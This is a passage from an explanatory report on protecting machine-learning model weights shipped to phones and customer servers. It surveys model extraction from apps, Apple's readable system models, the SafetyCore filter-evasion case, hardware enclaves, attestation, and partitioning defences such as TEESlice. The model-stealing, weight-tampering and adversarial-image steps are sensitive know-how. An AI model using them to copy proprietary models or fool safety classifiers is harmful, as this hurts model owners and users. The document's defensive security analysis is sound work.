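The eight quantized executables were harder to reconstruct because the compiler can merge each layer's scale with other multiplications, so Li and colleagues sometimes knew a layer's weights only up to an unknown multiplier. They estimated the multipliers by training on the original program's outputs, which takes far less data than training a whole surrogate because there are few numbers to find. On average, the reconstructions chose the same top answer as the originals 72% of the time. Quantization is common on phones, so this weaker result may be the more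 relevant one for our skin-cancer app. The attack might work better today, since current language models are much better at reading code than GPT-4o. But a thief could recognize all 12 of the networks tested, and an unusual architecture would probably be harder to reconstruct.

### What Apple ships

The apps in these studies came from many developers with different skills and budgets. Apple controls the phone, the operating system and the inference engine, so its own models are a good test of how much protection a well-resourced company chooses to use.

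In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) examined the models that Apple builds into its operating systems to filter text messages, predict battery use, suggest contacts and analyze photographs. They collected 1,137 artifacts (files and bundles) from six software images for iPhones, iPads, Macs and Apple TVs and from two devices. One of the devices was a virtual iPhone running iOS 26.1 that they had jailbroken, which removes Apple's restrictions on what the owner can do.

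For many of the artifacts, the team tested whether the weights were readable by interpreting a sample of each weight file as 32-bit numbers. Real weights produce mostly moderate values. Encrypted bytes look random, so they would almost certainly include some enormous values and fail the test. Other formats store their weights in known places, so the team looked for them there directly.

The study found readable weights in 368 of the 1,137 artifacts, about a third. These included 281 weight files totalling 370 MiB. For 43 of them, the evidence was weak because every number in the sample was the same, as in a long run of zeros. Without those, 238 files remain, totalling 177 MiB.

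Apple doesn't necessarily encrypt the other two thirds. The sampling test couldn't classify just over half of all the weight files, so the team read these with software written for their formats. They found no encryption in any format their tools recognized. They also converted 155 compiled models into a form that standard desktop software could load and run. The totals count copies of the same model on different platforms separately, so they reflect how Apple stores models more than how many it has.

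The researchers also changed weights in one of Apple's models, which predicts whether the system should group a set of events together or show the most recent one. Overwriting four weights (16 bytes of the weight file) changed the model's answer on seven of eight test inputs and produced a tie on the eighth. They saw no check on the file before the system used it.

This edit required much more control over the device than reading the weights did. Apple devices start from a signed and sealed copy of the system files. An attacker with full privileges on a normal iPhone can read the models in that copy but can't alter them. The team had to suspend the seal on their jailbroken device, and a restart restored the original model. They tested the edited model directly and did not observe an iPhone feature misbehaving as a result.

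The seal protects the model's integrity, meaning that nobody has changed it, but not its confidentiality. Agyemang and colleagues recommend that the system check each model's fingerprint when the model loads. This check would have caught their edits but would not stop copying, and an attacker with enough control to make those edits might be able to remove the check.

The team sent Apple three reports, about a model that crashes any app that loads it, internal build labels that Apple left in its models, and a leaked internal storage path. Apple reproduced the crash but declined all three reports, saying the findings don't cross a security boundary. The researchers agreed that the crash was a reliability problem, not a vulnerability. They never reported the missing check on weights, because exploiting it requires control of the device, so Apple's reply does not cover the 16-byte edit.

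### Three models that drew attention

People outside these companies have also gone looking for particular models on their own devices, and three cases became well known.

In August 2021, Apple announced that it would compare photos being uploaded to iCloud with known images of child sexual abuse. The phone would use NeuralHash, a neural network designed to give similar-looking pictures the same short fingerprint. Within two weeks, a developer had extracted a version of NeuralHash from an iOS release already on people's phones. Others soon produced unrelated pictures with matching fingerprints. Apple replied that this was not the final version and that a separate check on its servers would catch false matches. It abandoned the plan in December 2022.

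SafetyCore is an Android service that Google introduced in November 2024. Its model detects nudity in pictures so that Google Messages can blur them and show a warning. Guyomard and colleagues, of the French company Skyld AI, found the model on a Pixel 6 as an ordinary, unencrypted file. They used it to calculate tiny changes that made Google Messages blur harmless pictures. The same method can make the model miss explicit pictures, though the team chose not to illustrate this. Because phones share the same model, pictures altered this way should work on all of them until Google changes the model.

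The third case is a much larger model, Gemini Nano, which Google's Chrome browser uses for features such as scam detection and summarizing web pages. According to Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025), the browser chooses between versions with about two billion and four billion parameters, depending on the computer's graphics processor. It downloads the model when a feature first needs it and replaces the whole file with each update. For some features, Chrome also downloads LoRA weights alongside the main model, a small addition that adapts it to one task.

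Many users didn't know this was happening. In May 2026 some of them found an unexplained file of several gigabytes on their computers and suspected a virus (Android Authority, *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy*, 2026). Google confirmed that the file was Gemini Nano and said that in February it had begun to offer a setting for removing the model. Not every computer had the file. Engadget's reporter did not find it on a second Mac or on a colleague's laptop (*Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*).

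The complaints about Gemini Nano concerned consent and disk space, not theft. The case shows that Google is willing to put a model of this size on customers' computers, where it has to expect that curious people will examine it. It doesn't show how well Google protects the weights, since a file stored on a computer isn't necessarily readable.

### When a readable model is acceptable

Sun and colleagues contacted 12 major vendors whose models they had obtained, and five replied. One hadn't realized that its models could leak, and another hadn't understood how serious a leak could be. A third was waiting for hardware that could protect models properly. A fourth assumed that malicious users might eventually obtain some of the model data but couldn't make practical use of it. The fifth already encrypted its models and was working on stronger protection.

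The fourth vendor was treating its model much as software companies have long treated compiled programs. These companies know that a skilled person can take a program apart, and they sell it anyway. They rely on the effort this takes, frequent updates and the law for protection, and they keep anything that must stay secret on their own servers. Apple's response to the three reports is consistent with this attitude. Apple treats access to other people's data and processes as a security issue, but not what device owners can learn from their own devices.

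Leaving a model readable is reasonable when a copy is worth little. The Apple model that the researchers altered with 16 bytes has a weight file of 208 bytes, which can hold at most 52 weights at the usual 32-bit precision, so a copy would probably be of little use to a competitor. A copy is also worth little if anyone could reproduce the model cheaply from a public backbone or from its outputs, or if the model is useful only with the rest of the product. Leaving a model readable can also help outsiders check what it does.

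The comparison with compiled programs works less well for a model that is itself the product. In 2021 a license for offline face-recognition software could cost between $50,000 and $200,000 a year, according to the price list that Sun and colleagues cite. They estimated that stealing a model could save a competitor about $772,000 in development costs. Most of that is a year's salary for five engineers, so a competitor that could fine-tune a public backbone instead would save much less by stealing. But a vendor that sells the same model to dozens of app makers can lose its advantage if just one of them is careless, and may want to watermark the model so that it can trace copies.

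Accepting that attackers can read a model is also risky when the model is used for security. Of the 1,468 apps in the 2021 study, 872 used liveness detection, often to stop people from opening accounts or taking out loans in someone else's name. An attacker who has the weights can privately test ways to fool the model as many times as they like. A bank using such a model would do better to add a check on its own server than to depend on the weights staying secret.

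The maker of the skin-cancer app could decide to accept the risk of losing the commercial value of its fine-tuning. But the weights may also reveal something about the clinics' patients, whose photographs were used in training. Before shipping the model as a readable file, the maker should test how much an attacker could learn about those patients from the weights. If an attacker could learn too much, the maker may need to retrain the model or keep it off the phone.

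## Can the whole model run inside a hardware enclave?

The maker of the skin-cancer app could run its whole model inside an enclave, where the phone's operating system can't read the weights. For a long time this was practical only for small models, because enclaves had little memory and usually couldn't use the GPU. Newer designs have eased both limits. The protection can slow a data-centre GPU by as little as 1–3%, and a research system has run a language model with eight billion parameters inside TrustZone. An app maker's bigger problem is that phone manufacturers decide what goes into the enclave.

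### How an enclave hides a computation

An operating system can normally read any app's memory because it controls which memory each app may use. An enclave adds a check beneath the operating system, in hardware or in a hypervisor, that the operating system can't switch off.

TrustZone divides an Arm processor into a normal world, which runs Android and its apps, and a secure world, which runs a separate small operating system and programs called trusted applications. A hardware controller marks up to eight continuous blocks of memory as secure and refuses requests for them from the normal world. It also checks requests from other components, because a GPU or a camera can read memory without going through the processor. TrustZone does not encrypt the secure memory, so the threat model in *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) excludes attackers who read the memory chips directly.

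Intel's SGX protects part of a single program. The processor encrypts the enclave's data before it leaves the chip, so the operating system can read only ciphertext. Intel stopped including SGX in new desktop processors in 2021, so it now matters mainly on servers.

Other enclaves protect a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer with its own operating system. Android's hypervisor, pKVM, gives such a machine some of the phone's memory and removes that memory from the map it keeps for the main operating system. The memory can consist of many small scattered pieces, which are easier to find than one large block. But the extra map slows down everything else on the phone. Wang, Shi and colleagues measured the slowdown from this kind of protection on ordinary benchmark programs, and it averaged 2.0% and was 9.8% at worst. The hypervisor must also separately control which components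 can read memory directly.

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) builds similar isolation into the processor, using protected virtual machines called realms. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP do this on servers. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs can connect to a virtual machine protected by TDX or SEV-SNP, which extends the isolation to the GPU.

| Enclave | What it isolates | Memory for a model | Accelerators |
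|---|---|---|---|
| TrustZone | A secure world beside the main system | Often about 10 MB; over 8 GB in TZ-LLM | Usually outside; TZ-LLM admits one |
| SGX | Part of one program | About 93 MB on early chips; up to 512 GB per processor on newer servers | Outside |
| pKVM | A virtual machine on a phone | What the phone can spare | Usually outside |
| Arm CCA | A virtual machine (realm) | What the device can spare | Outside at first; a later extension can admit them |
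| Confidential GPU | A server's virtual machine and its GPUs | 183 GB on each NVIDIA B200 | Inside |

Huang and colleagues also describe ASGARD, a research design that gives a phone's protected virtual machine its own secure access to accelerators.

### Getting the model into the enclave

An enclave can't protect a model that arrives in readable form. The model owner therefore sends the model encrypted and holds back the key until the enclave has shown what software it is running. Oesch and colleagues note that RATS, an internet standard for attestation, describes this arrangement. The process has six steps, and the model owner has to trust somebody or something at each one.

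1. The device starts with secure boot. Code fixed in the chip checks the signature on the first program, which checks the signature on the next, and so on. The model owner trusts the chip and everyone who holds a signing key.

2. The device measures the software it loads by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the software changes. A common method updates a running measurement *M* for each component: M ← hash(M, hash(component)). The final value then depends on every component and on their order. The model owner trusts the code that takes the measurements.

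3. The chip signs the measurement. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, NVIDIA fuses the private signing key into the chip during manufacture and never exposes it to software. The signed evidence can also vouch for an encryption key that belongs to the enclave, as Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains, so that only this enclave can open the reply. The model owner trusts the manufacturer, and trusts that nobody has extracted a signing key from a genuine chip.

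4. A verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved values. NVIDIA runs a service that checks evidence from the GPU and the main processor together. The model owner trusts whoever maintains the list, including to remove software with known flaws.

5. A key-release service sends the decryption key if the evidence meets the model owner's policy. The model owner trusts the service's administrators, who could change the policy or release the key to the wrong machine.

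6. The enclave decrypts the weights in its protected memory. According to Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*, this keeps them from the host's operating system, its hypervisor and its administrators. The model owner trusts the processor's isolation and the inference program inside, because attestation shows which program is running but not whether it is free of bugs.

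Companies are still working out a common format for these policies. In September 2026, the company OPAQUE proposed an open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, for tying weights to approved hardware. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips. The demonstration therefore didn't test whether real hardware would supply the evidence the standard requires.

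Some devices have to start without an internet connection, so they can't get the model's decryption key from a server. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* describes a design that burns a secret into the device's fuses before the customer receives it. Only the secure world can read the secret, and the enclave derives the key from it. This would suit a company that makes its own cameras or drones. The maker of the skin-cancer app never handles its customers' phones, so it couldn't use this method without the manufacturer's help. With this method, a model owner also can't withhold the key later if someone finds a flaw in the device's software.

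### Small models in TrustZone

*NNSplitter* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2023) reports that TrustZone systems often leave about 10 MB for trusted applications. Many image models are bigger than that. Developers also can't simply move a Linux program into the secure world, which lacks many of the functions the program expects.

*Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs*, from October 2026, tries to solve the second problem with WebAssembly, a portable instruction format first used in web browsers. The researchers put a small program that runs WebAssembly inside the secure world, so that a model compiled to this format can run there without rewriting. They tested it on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, a board for robots and cameras. The secure world ran OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for TrustZone. They ran MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier of the kind a skin-cancer app might use, 500 times on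 one photograph.

The model was 5.6% slower in the enclave than the same WebAssembly program on ordinary Linux, which is the source of the 6% overhead in the paper's abstract. But an app maker with no enclave would have no reason to use WebAssembly, and an ordinary compiled program on Linux took half as long as the enclave version. About nine tenths of the extra time came from WebAssembly and the rest from TrustZone.

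The compiled version of MobileNetV2 was 14.9 MB, too large for OP-TEE to load, so the team couldn't test it inside the enclave. They did compare compiled code and WebAssembly, each inside and outside the enclave, on a set of standard numerical programs. Moving compiled code into the enclave added 2.6% to its running time, and switching to WebAssembly inside the enclave added another 22%.

These times leave out decryption and the signature check, which happen when the model starts. Decryption time grew in proportion to the size of the file. The enclave also had no access to the board's GPU and could run only one thread, so it would probably be more than twice as slow as a normal app that uses the GPU. The tool that prepared the model supports only about half of the operations in ONNX, a common model format, so many models wouldn't run without changes.

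Researchers have also tested small image models on Arm CCA. *GuaranTEE* (2024) counted instructions in a simulator instead of measuring time because its authors had no CCA hardware. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (2025) reports that running a model in a realm had 17–22% overhead compared with an ordinary virtual machine, and loading the model had 16–41%. These figures also appear to be based on instruction counts, so the slowdown on a real device could be different.

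### A language model in TrustZone

A language model needs far more memory than an image classifier. Llama-3-8B takes up about 8 GB even with its weights compressed to eight bits each, and phones have at most 24 GB. Reserving 8 GB for the enclave permanently would leave other apps short of memory. If the memory is allocated only when the user asks a question, the phone first has to move other apps' data to free a continuous block.

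Wang, Shi and colleagues measured a simple version of this. Before the model could start on a 512-token prompt, it needed 11.6 seconds of preparation: 2.3 to start the software, up to 4.2 to clear the memory, 0.9 to decrypt the weights, and most of the rest to read them from storage. Processing the prompt on the main processor then took 164 seconds. The board's neural processing unit (NPU), an AI accelerator, could do that 12.5 times faster, in about 13 seconds. Researchers have often put the slowdown from running a whole model in an enclave at up to 50 times, and most of a slowdown that large probably comes from not using the accelerator.

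TZ-LLM, the team's own system, lets the enclave share the NPU with ordinary apps. It leaves scheduling and power management to the ordinary NPU driver and puts only about a thousand lines of driver code in the secure world. Copying over the whole driver and the code it depends on would add about 60,000 lines, any of which could contain a flaw. Before each protected job, the small secure driver cuts the normal world off from the NPU, waits for any ordinary job to finish, and only then lets the NPU read secure memory. If it allowed this access earlier, an ordinary job still running could copy the weights.

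TZ-LLM also avoids much of the delay from loading the model. A language model uses its layers in a fixed order, so the system can fetch and decrypt later layers while it runs the earlier ones. When the phone has memory to spare, TZ-LLM keeps the first layers in the enclave between requests so that the next answer can start immediately.

Across different models and tasks, TZ-LLM took 5.2–28.3% longer on average to produce the first token than an unprotected version that used the same loading method, and it produced later tokens 1.3–4.9% more slowly. A user would hardly notice the difference. But these results come from a development board, not a retail phone, and TZ-LLM required changes to both the main operating system and the secure one.

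An app maker can't make those changes to its customers' phones because the manufacturer controls the secure world and normally has to sign every trusted application that runs there. Huang and colleagues conclude that phones still lack widely adopted enclave software that developers could use to run their models. For now, the maker of the skin-cancer app would need a partnership with each manufacturer, or a feature that Google or Apple offered to all developers.

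### Confidential GPUs

Server owners have better options. *Confidential computing* protects data while a program uses it, by running the program in an enclave that can attest to its software. On a server with NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, the main processor protects a virtual machine, and the hardware encrypts traffic between that machine and the GPU. It can also encrypt traffic between GPUs in systems that have several. Eight B200 GPUs together have about 1.4 TB of usable memory, so memory is no longer a serious obstacle for most models.

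In confidential mode, the GPU calculates at almost full speed, and most of the slowdown comes from communication. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that handing the GPU one task took about 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. A language model can need many small tasks for each token. In a test program that imitated a language model, each step involved 181 tasks and took 2.4 times as long in confidential mode. The 12 extra microseconds per task account for about 2.2 of the 3.7 milliseconds added to each step. When the researchers recorded the tasks once and submitted them as a single bundle, the slowdown fell to 4%.

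How much speed a model loses inside an enclave depends heavily on the software settings. Asad and Grunseid measured losses of 30–40% with some standard settings. With better settings, a model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its speed on four GPUs and 3% on eight. Training on eight GPUs was still slowed by 10–13%, because the GPUs have to exchange so much encrypted data. Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company. They measured how much the protection slows the model but did not test whether it is secure.

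Results on the older H100 were less favorable. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two language models for Mozilla's Anonym on a server rented from Google Cloud. The first token took 21.8% longer with the smaller model and 27.8% longer with the larger one, and total output fell by 15% and 17.5% respectively. (The paper gives 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the slower speed.) The team didn't investigate what caused the slowdown, so better software settings might have reduced it. They also ran the tests with secure boot off, though a model owner would want it on, and the paper doesn't claim that its configuration was secure.

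### Proprietary models on customers' servers

Some customers can't send their data to an outside service. Suppose a hospital wants to run the skin-cancer model on its own server to keep its patients' photographs from the model's maker, but the maker doesn't want the hospital to have the weights.

NVIDIA has published a reference design for this situation, and its *Trust & Threat Model* lists who may see what. The customer (the "enterprise data owner") controls the inputs, outputs and logs but never gets the unencrypted weights or their keys. The platform operator runs the physical server and doesn't get them either. The model provider has no access to the customer's infrastructure or stored data. In our example, even a hospital administrator with full control of the server's main operating system should be unable to read the weights, but could still switch the server off.

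The document also lists threats the design does not cover, including flaws in the inference program, a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service, side channels and physical attacks. The last two matter a great deal when the server is in the customer's own building.

Several companies sell proprietary models for customers' own data centres, though they describe the protection less precisely. Google offers Gemini through Google Distributed Cloud, which runs Google services on customers' premises. Dell, which supplies servers for it, states that the model and the data remain encrypted "all the way from system memory to GPU memory". According to NVIDIA's announcement of the service, as carried by IT-Online, confidential computing protects customers' prompts and fine-tuning data from being viewed or changed, and protects sensitive code in Gemini from "unauthorized access".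 That phrase presumably covers access by the customer's administrators, but it is vaguer than NVIDIA's list of roles. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA reports that Dell and SpaceXAI use its Blackwell GPUs to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises.

In December 2026, Amazon announced that customers could run Anthropic's Claude models in their own data centres (*AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations*, 2026). The service, AWS AI Factories, is also getting OpenAI's models, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026). The customer provides the building, power and network connection, and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, installs and operates the machines.

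AWS promises that neither it nor Anthropic can see the customer's data, and *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Amazon's Nitro v7 hardware enforces this. That protects the customer from its suppliers, but it doesn't settle how well the weights are protected from the customer. Although the customer has less control than a phone's owner, because AWS runs the software and customers reach Claude only by sending it requests, the machines are still in the customer's building.

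### Flaws in TrustZone software

An enclave keeps out the main operating system only if the software inside the enclave works correctly. In 2016 the security researcher Gal Beniamini used two flaws in Qualcomm's TrustZone software to extract keys that protected the encrypted storage of Android phones. Beniamini first took over one trusted application and then the secure operating system beneath it. An attacker who got that far could also read a model in another trusted application.

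A flaw in enclave software can leak keys even if it doesn't let the attacker take over the enclave. In 2022 Shakevsky, Ronen and Wool showed this with a trusted application that encrypted keys on Samsung's Galaxy phones. The encryption method needs a fresh number each time, but the application let software in the normal world choose the number. By making it use the same number twice, the researchers could recover keys that were supposed to stay in the secure world. Newer Galaxy phones used a safer format by default, but the researchers could make the application create keys in the older, unsafe format. If a model's decryption key leaks this way, the attacker can decrypt the model file without seeing inside the enclave.

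Manufacturers can fix such flaws with an update, but the old software still carries a valid signature. A phone's owner may be able to reinstall it and exploit the flaw again, unless the phone blocks older versions. A model owner who uses attestation can refuse to send a key to a phone with outdated software, if the attestation evidence includes the software version.

Adding AI software to the enclave gives attackers more code to search for flaws. Wang, Shi and colleagues limit the damage by running their NPU driver with few privileges. Their design doesn't rely on other trusted applications being secure, but it does rely on the program that runs the language model and on the secure operating system, which had about 17,000 lines of code before they added anything.

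### Computing on encrypted weights

With homomorphic encryption, the phone could do the arithmetic without an enclave and send the encrypted answer to the model owner's server for decryption. To keep the diagnosis private, the phone could add a secret random number to the encrypted answer before sending it, then subtract that number from the decrypted result.

However, a dishonest user could send the server an encrypted weight instead of an answer, and the server would send back the decrypted weight. To prevent this, the phone would have to prove that it had run the model, which takes more computation. The app would also stop working offline.

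The computation is already very slow without such a proof. In 2024 Moon, Yoo and colleagues needed about ten minutes on one GPU to process 128 tokens with BERT-base, a language model of about 110 million parameters. A GPU normally does this in milliseconds. They also had an easier problem, because they encrypted the user's text but not the weights. If the weights are encrypted, every layer after the first has to multiply encrypted numbers by encrypted numbers, which is slower than multiplying them by ordinary ones. Faster methods and special chips may reduce the time, but computation would have to become enormously faster for a phone to run even a small model this way.

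## Can part of the model be left readable outside the enclave?

An app maker that can't run its whole model in an enclave could put only the most sensitive part there and leave the rest on the phone's GPU. This arrangement, called partition, uses less of the enclave's scarce memory and lets most of the arithmetic run at full speed. But the phone's owner can read everything outside the enclave, so partition works only if the readable part is of little use without the hidden part.

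If a model was fine-tuned from a public backbone, the readable part is usually very useful to an attacker, who can substitute the backbone's weights for the hidden ones. Partitioning works much better when the model owner separates the secret part before training.

### Which part to hide

The early layers of an image model tend to respond to general features such as colors, while later layers are more specific to the model's task. *DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) put the last layers in TrustZone because earlier research had found that they reveal the most about the training data. The team tested this protection against membership inference on several image models. One was a published version of AlexNet, an older network, trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. When the attacker could see the whole model, 84.7% of the images they picked out as training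 images were in the training data. Hiding the output layer alone reduced this to 51.1%, about as good as guessing, and added about 3% to the processor time. Hiding the first layers instead did little to reduce the attacker's success. The team did not test whether an attacker could copy the model.

*Serdab* (Elgamal and Nahrstedt, 2020) splits models to protect home-security video on edge devices and cloud servers. It keeps the first layers in an enclave because their output no longer looks much like the original picture. It ran up to 4.7 times as fast as running the whole network in one enclave. Because Serdab was designed to protect the user's data, it did not need to hide the weights from a device owner.

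*TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two other approaches in its survey of the field. Magnitude hides the weights with the largest absolute values, because changing a few of these can ruin a model's accuracy. SOTER hides randomly chosen layers from the middle of the network and multiplies the weights of the others by a secret number. For many layers, this multiplies the output by the same number, which the enclave can undo.

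Magnitude relies on the fact that a model works badly without its largest weights, but an attacker who can find good replacements for them can avoid that loss of performance.

### An attacker who has the public backbone

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, tested all four partitions against an attacker who can download public models and controls everything on the device except the enclave. They assume the enclave is secure, including against side channels. The attacker can also query the protected model, but only with a set of images less than 1% the size of its training set. For CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images, that means fewer than 500 queries.

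The protected model returns only labels, without confidence scores. To check that this was realistic, the team examined 24 popular Android apps, and all of them showed only labels.

The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker works out the model's architecture from the readable layers and the outputs, and downloads a public model with the same or an equivalent architecture.
2. They copy the readable private weights into the matching places in the public model. The hidden places keep their public weights.
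3. They submit images to the protected model, record its labels, and train the combined model on them to produce a surrogate.
4. They use the surrogate's confidence scores to guess which images were in the private training set.

The main results cover three image networks, AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG16, each trained on four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 (larger photographs of similar subjects) and UTKFace (faces). The team set up each partition as its designers recommended, then compared the surrogates with those of a black-box attacker who had the same public model and query budget but no private weights.

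| What the enclave holds | Surrogate's accuracy relative to black-box | If the black-box surrogate scored 20% |
|---|---:|---:|
| The whole model | 1.00× | 20% |
| A random 20% of layers (SOTER) | 3.76× | 75% |
| The largest 1% of weights (Magnitude) | 3.91× | 78% |
| The last layer (DarkneTZ) | 3.92× | 78% |
| The first four layers (Serdab) | 4.03× | 81% |
| Nothing | 4.28× | 86% |

The last column is only an illustration, since black-box accuracy varied between tests. (The paper's introduction gives 3.76–3.92× for the partitions and 4.24× for no protection, which differ slightly from its detailed results.) In one test, with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the black-box surrogate was right 19.9% of the time. With only the last layer hidden, the surrogate was right 87.6% of the time, compared with 95.9% for a fully readable model.

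These ratios are so large partly because the black-box attack was weak. CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so guessing would be right 10% of the time, and the black-box surrogates were right only 15–24% of the time. If a black-box attacker could reach 60%, even a perfect copy would be only 1.67 times as accurate. Showing confidence scores or allowing more queries would probably strengthen the black-box attack and shrink the ratios, without making any of the partitions safer. It matters more to a model owner that most of the surrogates built from partitioned models were nearly as accurate as a fully readable model.

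### Why the hidden part is easy to replace

Zhang and colleagues blame the order in which the model owner trains and splits the model. Fine-tuning normally changes the weights throughout a network. If *pₗ* stands for the public weights of layer *l*, the private weights are

wₗ = pₗ + Δₗ,

where Δₗ is what the layer gained from the private data. The attacker can read *wₗ* for every layer outside the enclave. For a hidden layer they start with *pₗ*, which is often close to the right answer, and need to learn only the missing Δₗ from their queries.

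An attacker can easily train a replacement for a hidden last layer, although one copied from a public model usually won't work because it sorts images into the wrong categories for the new task. Suppose the maker of the skin-cancer app hides only the model's last layer. The readable layers have learned from the clinics' photographs how to turn a picture of a mole into useful measurements. The attacker just has to train a simple classifier on those measurements, which may take only a few hundred labelled photographs.

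This also explains why DarkneTZ protected the training data so much better in its designers' tests than in the later benchmark. The designers' attacker examined the visible layers, whereas the benchmark's attacker first rebuilt the missing layer and then studied the surrogate's confidence scores. Against DarkneTZ, the benchmark's attacker correctly guessed whether an image was in the training set 64% of the time on average, compared with about 70% with no protection and 50% for random guessing. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, hiding the last layer reduced the attacker's accuracy only from 82.8% to 81.1%.

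### Why no single split worked for every model

The obvious remedy is to put more of the model in the enclave. For each partition method, the benchmark team looked for the cheapest split *C* that satisfied

|risk(C) − risk(whole model hidden)| < ε,

where the risk is the accuracy of the surrogate, ε is a small tolerance, and the cost is the share of the model's arithmetic that runs in the enclave.

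To reduce model copying to the black-box level, the enclave had to do an average of 82% of the arithmetic when it held the last layers, 91% when it held the largest weights, and about 95% when it held the first layers or random ones. Running this much in the enclave saves little time over running the whole model there. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that an enclave calculates about 30 times more slowly than a GPU, so if a share *f* of the arithmetic runs in the enclave, the total time is roughly 30*f* + (1 − *f*) times the GPU's. With 82% in the enclave, the model takes about 25 times as long as it would entirely on the GPU, compared with 30 times entirely in the enclave.

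The best split also varied unpredictably. For ResNet-18 trained on faces, hiding the last layers, which did 37% of the arithmetic, was enough, but for the same network trained on any of the other three datasets, the team had to hide everything. Li and colleagues later added two larger networks and found a similar pattern. With one of them, ResNet-34, hiding the largest 1% of weights limited the attacker's surrogate to 14% accuracy on CIFAR-10 but allowed 75% on CIFAR-100.

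The maker of the skin-cancer app therefore can't rely on a split that worked for someone else's model. It would have to attack its own model under many splits, and would still learn only how well they resist the attacks it tried.

### Separating the secret part before training

The same team's alternative, TEESlice, keeps private data from ever affecting the readable weights. The model owner builds the model in five steps:

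1. Choose a public backbone and leave its weights unchanged.
2. Add small private layers, called slices, that connect nearby layers of the backbone. Each is about 18 times smaller than the backbone layer it connects to. The output of each slice is multiplied by an adjustable number, α, that controls how much the slice affects the model.
3. Train the slices and their α values on the private data, with a penalty for complexity as well as for wrong answers.
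4. Remove the slices with the smallest α values and retrain. Repeat this as long as the model keeps at least 99% of the accuracy of an ordinary fine-tuned model. If the accuracy falls too low, continue training before removing any more.
5. Put the remaining slices in the enclave and run most of the backbone on the GPU.

The phone's owner can read the backbone, but they could have downloaded it anyway.

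The values that pass between the GPU and the enclave also need protection, because an attacker who could see everything that enters and leaves a slice might calculate its weights, in the same way as for a linear model. The enclave adds a random number, or mask, to each value before sending it to the GPU. Suppose the value is 5 and the backbone weight is 3. The enclave adds a mask of 7 and sends 12, the GPU returns 36, and the enclave subtracts 3 × 7 = 21 to get the answer, 15. The real system does this arithmetic using remainders after division by a large prime number, so that the masked value reveals nothing about the original.

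This trick works only for linear operations, so the enclave also runs the backbone's non-linear steps, such as setting negative values to zero. The enclave can also periodically check the GPU's answers. If *h* is the input to a layer with weights *W*, the enclave picks a random vector *s*, calculates *Ws* in advance, and checks that the GPU's answer multiplied by *s* equals *h* multiplied by *Ws*. This takes much less work than repeating the calculation.

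TEESlice kept the attacker close to black-box level. The surrogates were on average 1.23 times as accurate as black-box ones, or 25% in the illustration with a 20% baseline. Some individual results were worse. When TEESlice replaced a VGG16 model trained on CIFAR-10, the surrogate was right 31% of the time, compared with 15% for a black-box surrogate and 93% for a fully readable model. Guesses about the training data were no better than chance. When the team raised the query budget to as many as 30,000 images from CIFAR-100, they found no statistically significant difference between attacks on TEESlice and black-box attacks. The readable weights contain nothing private, so a cleverer way of analyzing them wouldn't help, and this is a better reason to trust the design than the test results.

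### What TEESlice costs

On average, TEESlice put about 5% of the arithmetic in the enclave. Zhang and colleagues tested its speed on a desktop computer with SGX and an ordinary GPU. TEESlice processed 41–86 images per second, on average about 18 times as many as with the whole model in SGX. The unprotected models were still 1.4 to 12 times faster than TEESlice. Moving data between the enclave and the GPU took 36% of TEESlice's running time. *Amulet* notes that the number of these exchanges grows with the number of protected layers.

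These speeds leave out the time needed to prepare the masks. In the example above, the enclave needs the product 3 × 7 = 21 before it sends anything to the GPU. For a real layer, preparing a mask takes about as much arithmetic as running the layer, and each mask is safe to use only once. A phone that checks a few moles a day could do this overnight, but a security camera that analyzes video all day would have no idle time for it. The model owner's server could prepare the masks instead, but the device would then need to download and store them.

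TEESlice had little effect on accuracy. For the ResNet-18 and VGG16 models, the average relative loss was about half a percent (the paper gives 0.34%). The largest drop was for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, from 79.9% to 76.8%. Most of the AlexNet models became more accurate because TEESlice replaced them with a larger ResNet-18 backbone.

These results depend on having a suitable backbone. An earlier system, eNNclave, also used unchanged public layers but trained only the last layer privately. In the same team's tests, its accuracy fell by 34% on average. TEESlice avoids this because its slices can adjust the backbone's intermediate results at many points. If the skin-cancer app's backbone had been trained only on everyday photographs, the app might need more or larger slices to recognize subtle differences between moles, which would take up more of the enclave. The app's maker would also have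 to retrain its existing model, which might be impossible if it had bought the model from another company or no longer had the clinics' photographs.

The approach can also work for language models, where the private slices can be LoRA weights, like those Chrome downloads alongside Gemini Nano. In a test with the language model BART, surrogates were right on average 55.5% of the time under TEESlice, 56.1% in black-box attacks, and 81.5% when the whole model was readable.

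Masking is harder in a language model, however, because its attention step, which relates tokens to one another, multiplies two values that both depend on the user's input. With the values *q* and *k* masked by *r* and *s*, the GPU would calculate

(q + r)(k + s) = qk + qs + rk + rs.

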